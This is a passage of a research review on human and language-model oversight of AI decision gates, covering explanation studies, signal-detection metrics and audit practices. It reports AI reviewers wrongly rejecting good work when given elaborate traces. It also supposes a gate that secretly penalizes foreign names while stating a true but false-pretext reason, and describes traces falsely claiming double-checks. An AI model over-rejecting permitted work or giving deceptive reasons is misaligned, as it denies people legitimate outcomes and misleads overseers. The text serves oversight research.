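| Predict how the forecast changes when an input changes | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error after studying five worked examples | 36.4% | 40.5% |
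| Recognize a reliable forecast | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Recognize a forecast based on corrupted data | 30.0% | 15.0% |

Only the last difference is statistically significant. The others are too uncertain to rule out a modest benefit.

The paper concludes that the presence of text alone raises readers' confidence, but the evidence for this is weaker. In the second experiment, average confidence rose from 3.81 to 3.95 out of 5 with the right narrative and to 3.90 with one about a different week. The increase to 3.90 was not quite statistically significant. In the first experiment, adding a narrative to the same figures did not significantly raise confidence.

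The result for corrupted data is the most relevant to gates. The researchers lowered past consumption figures in cold seasons and raised them in warm ones, then reran the forecasts. The narratives accurately described what had driven the bad forecasts, and this made the forecasts look sensible. A purchasing narrative could likewise correctly state that the payee counted as new but omit that half the supplier list had failed to load. Lukassen and colleagues suggest showing a separate warning about unusual inputs before the narrative.

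### People follow the text whether or not it is right

Experiments with people have had similar results. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 320 people judged whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned above a certain income. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and three-quarters also saw a narrative explanation that was neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive. The explanations did not significantly affect the accuracy of people's judgments. People who read neutral explanations followed the prediction more often than those who saw only the prediction, and much of the increase seemed to come from cases where the prediction was wrong.

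Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, found a similar pattern among 228 evaluators who made 3,002 decisions about real competition entries. Evaluators screened entries better with a language model's recommendations than without them. Adding a narrative made them follow the recommendations more often but did not improve their decisions further. Wright (2026) writes in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* that, in a newer version of the research, evaluators with narratives were especially likely to follow recommendations to reject, including wrong ones. If this carries over to gates, a narrative would do the most harm by leading reviewers to uphold mistaken denials.

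*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much such text helps and hurts. In one experiment, 623 people without medical training judged whether photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole, both alone and with AI, in either order. The AI classified 10 of each person's 12 images correctly. The table shows how much the AI's help changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

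| | Prediction and confidence only | With a language model's explanation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | +8.6 | +13.4 | +4.8 |
| AI wrong | −14.6 | −21.1 | −6.5 |

If these effects stayed the same at other error rates, the explanation would be worth adding only when

4.8 × p > 6.5 × (1 − p)

where p is the share of cases the AI gets right. That requires p to be above about 58%. A gate that is right 95% of the time overall could still fall below this on the cases it escalates, since those are the doubtful ones. An operator should therefore measure accuracy on escalated cases separately.

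Expertise seems to offer some protection against wrong AI suggestions. Medical students relied on the AI more than 153 primary care physicians did when both groups diagnosed a wider range of skin diseases. Wrong suggestions had little effect on the physicians' accuracy, but this is weaker evidence because their unaided accuracy was only 11.5% and could not have fallen far.

### Where explanations helped

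*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports the clearest benefit from explanations, using questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. People who saw a model's prediction with its explanation answered 72.5% correctly, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only the prediction and 60% for the model alone. Those who saw explanations also recovered from 47.5% of the model's errors, more than any other group. This is probably because an LSAT question contains everything needed to check the argument, whereas a reviewer who sees only a narrative and an invoice total has much less to check an explanation against.

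Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, had 101 radiologists diagnose 20 cases each. Those who received GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were right 7.2 percentage points more often than those who received a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues attribute the gain to radiologists spotting errors in the reasoning, but their other results only partly support this. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% against 75%). The benefit was no longer significant in cases where all the formats were equally right or wrong, although this restriction also excluded cases where the AI's help could have mattered most. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about 30% of the time with step-by-step reasoning, and about as often without it.

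People's accuracy can rise just because they follow a mostly correct system more often. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the rate at which people followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that was not significant. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

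### Whether readers notice a false reason

A reviewer can reach the right decision without noticing that the stated reason is false. When GPT-4's diagnosis was correct, radiologists followed it 90.8% of the time if its step-by-step explanation was also correct and 94.0% of the time if the explanation was wrong. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) describes earlier research in which most people who saw a flawed explanation for a correct decision tried to reconcile the two rather than doubt the decision.

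Explanations can reveal improper grounds if they are accurate and people read them. In a lending experiment reported in *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants were more likely to override an AI's recommendation when the explanation showed that the AI penalized women or non-white borrowers. But when participants' bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. Rewarding reviewers for speed might similarly discourage them from reading the stated reasons.

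Some false reasons fit everything in the case file. For example, the purchasing gate may secretly penalize foreign names but cite the payee being new, which is also true. It would be unfair to count a reviewer's failure to catch such a reason as a mistake.

### Detecting errors and leaning towards rejection

A long account of the work can instead make a language model reviewer reject too much. To detect this, an auditor has to measure how well the reviewer tells correct work from incorrect work separately from how readily it rejects.

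Suppose three reviewers each check 200 of the purchasing gate's verdicts, 100 correct and 100 wrong.

| Reviewer | Wrong verdicts rejected | Correct verdicts rejected | Decisions that are right | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84 | 16 | 84% | 2 | 0 |
| Suspicious | 98 | 50 | 74% | 2 | −1 |
| Perceptive | 93 | 7 | 93% | 3 | 0 |

The last two columns come from signal detection theory, a standard way to analyze such decisions:

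d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of wrong verdicts the reviewer rejects, and F is the share of correct verdicts it rejects. The function z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, so 84% becomes about 1, 50% becomes 0 and 16% becomes about −1. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the reviewer tells wrong verdicts from correct ones. The criterion, c, measures its leaning toward accepting or rejecting, and a negative value means it tends to reject. The suspicious reviewer is no worse than the ordinary one at telling verdicts apart, but it needs more evidence that a verdict is correct before accepting it. Changing its threshold for accepting verdicts would help, but replacing it with a more capable model might not.

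In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) applied this analysis to 4,551 judgments by five language models. Each model checked a restaurant recommendation against a user's criteria, such as budget, food and service. The recommendation either met every criterion or violated exactly one, and a customer review that revealed the violation was always shown. The researchers varied only whether each review included its restaurant's name and the procedural trace, an account of the steps the recommending system had supposedly taken. Some recommendations had no trace, while the most elaborate trace claimed that the system had double-checked the criterion the recommendation violated.

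Despite that false claim, the models rejected at least 99% of the bad recommendations at every level of detail, and they identified the right violation in 98% of those rejections. But three of the five models also rejected far more good recommendations as the trace became more detailed.

| Good recommendations rejected | No trace, unlabeled reviews | Elaborate trace, unlabeled reviews | No trace, labeled reviews | Elaborate trace, labeled reviews |
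|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 58% | 96% | 25% | 65% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 53% | 75% | 26% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 58% | 5% | 30% |

The other two, both Claude Opus models, changed much less. Across all five models, a detailed trace lowered accuracy from 80% to 70% when the reviews were unlabeled. Sensitivity barely changed (from 2.42 to 2.66), while the criterion moved from −0.94 to −1.59.

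When the reviews had no labels, about 60% of the reasons the models gave for rejecting good recommendations were that they could not tell which restaurant a review described. When the reviews had labels, no model gave this reason. The models reported these reasons themselves, but wrong rejections also fell with labels, which supports them. In many of the remaining rejections, the model treated a criterion as violated because no review confirmed it. The worst model, Qwen3-Next, reported an average confidence of 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one, so its confidence did not help identify its mistakes.

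If half of 1,000 recommendations were bad, the detailed trace would prevent about 7 missed errors and cause about 105 more wrong rejections. It would be worth including only if a missed error did at least 15 times as much harm as a wrong rejection. That could be true of a payment to a fraudster, but not of most routine invoices.

The experiment does not show how the models would do if the evidence against a recommendation were hidden or missing. It also did not include people, who tended to accept too much in the other experiments.

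### Changing how reviewers work

Reviewers look for shortcuts. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who use coding agents and found that they aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that code was correct. A fluent explanation offers a similar shortcut, and four practices might help reviewers rely on it less.

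| Practice | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Judge the case before reading the narrative | Tested in skin diagnosis, with mixed results |
| Show the evidence beside each reason | Similar designs tested, with mostly good results |
| Put known-false narratives in the queue | Proposed as a routine check; experiments have used similar texts |
| Track how often reviewers overturn verdicts | Proposed as a routine check; experiments have used similar measures |

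Xu and colleagues had some participants judge each image before seeing the AI's answer and others after. Final accuracy did not differ. Seeing the AI's answer first tended to increase the share of people who were right only when the AI was right. The average increase was 8.4 percentage points among the public, which was not significant, and 19 points among physicians who read a language model's explanations. Spitzer and colleagues, however, cite research in which suggestions helped physicians most when they came before the physicians had formed a hypothesis. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) notes that designs which withhold AI advice at first reduce overreliance, but people like them less. An operator could still ask reviewers for a judgment before they read the narrative on a sample of cases, then compare it with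 their final one to see how often the narrative changes their minds and in which direction.

Evidence beside each reason lets the reviewer check it without searching the file. For instance, the screen could show the closest matches in the supplier list next to the reason "new payee". In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI answers about documents faster with either retrieved passages or a model's explanation. The explanations increased reliance on the AI and were associated with poorer error detection, while the passages reduced reliance. When answers combined several facts, however, people were slightly less accurate with either aid than with the document alone. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) organized coding agents' work into groups of actions linked to the original records. In most settings, this helped eight language models identify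 decisions that a user should check and find the evidence for them.

To test whether reviewers notice false reasons, an auditor could take 100 closed cases with correct verdicts, give 50 of them a reason that the file contradicts, and give the other 50 reasons already checked against the file. Reviewers would have to judge both whether the verdict is right and whether the reasons match the file, because the first question alone would not reveal a missed falsehood. Suppose one reviewer flags 30 of the false narratives and 5 of the true ones, and another flags 45 and 25. The second catches more, but mostly by being more suspicious, and is slightly worse at telling false narratives from true ones (d′ of 1.3 against 1.5). With only 50 false narratives, the first reviewer's 60% detection rate is uncertain by about 14 points either way. Reviewers should know that the queue contains such cases,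 and the software must prevent their answers from triggering real payments.

Including true narratives follows Chen and colleagues' recommendation to track how often an AI overseer rejects work known to be good.

The rate at which reviewers overturn verdicts is easy to collect, but it doesn't show whether they overturn the right ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 denials are wrong. A reviewer who overturns 90 wrong denials and 10 correct ones has the same 10% rate as one who overturns 10 wrong denials and 90 correct ones. To tell them apart, the operator needs an independent decision on a sample of both upheld and overturned verdicts. The operator can also hide the narrative in a random half of cases, as the experiments did. If reviewers overturn 10% of denials without the narrative and 4% with it, the operator can use the sample to check whether those who saw the narrative overturned fewer correct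 denials or fewer wrong ones.
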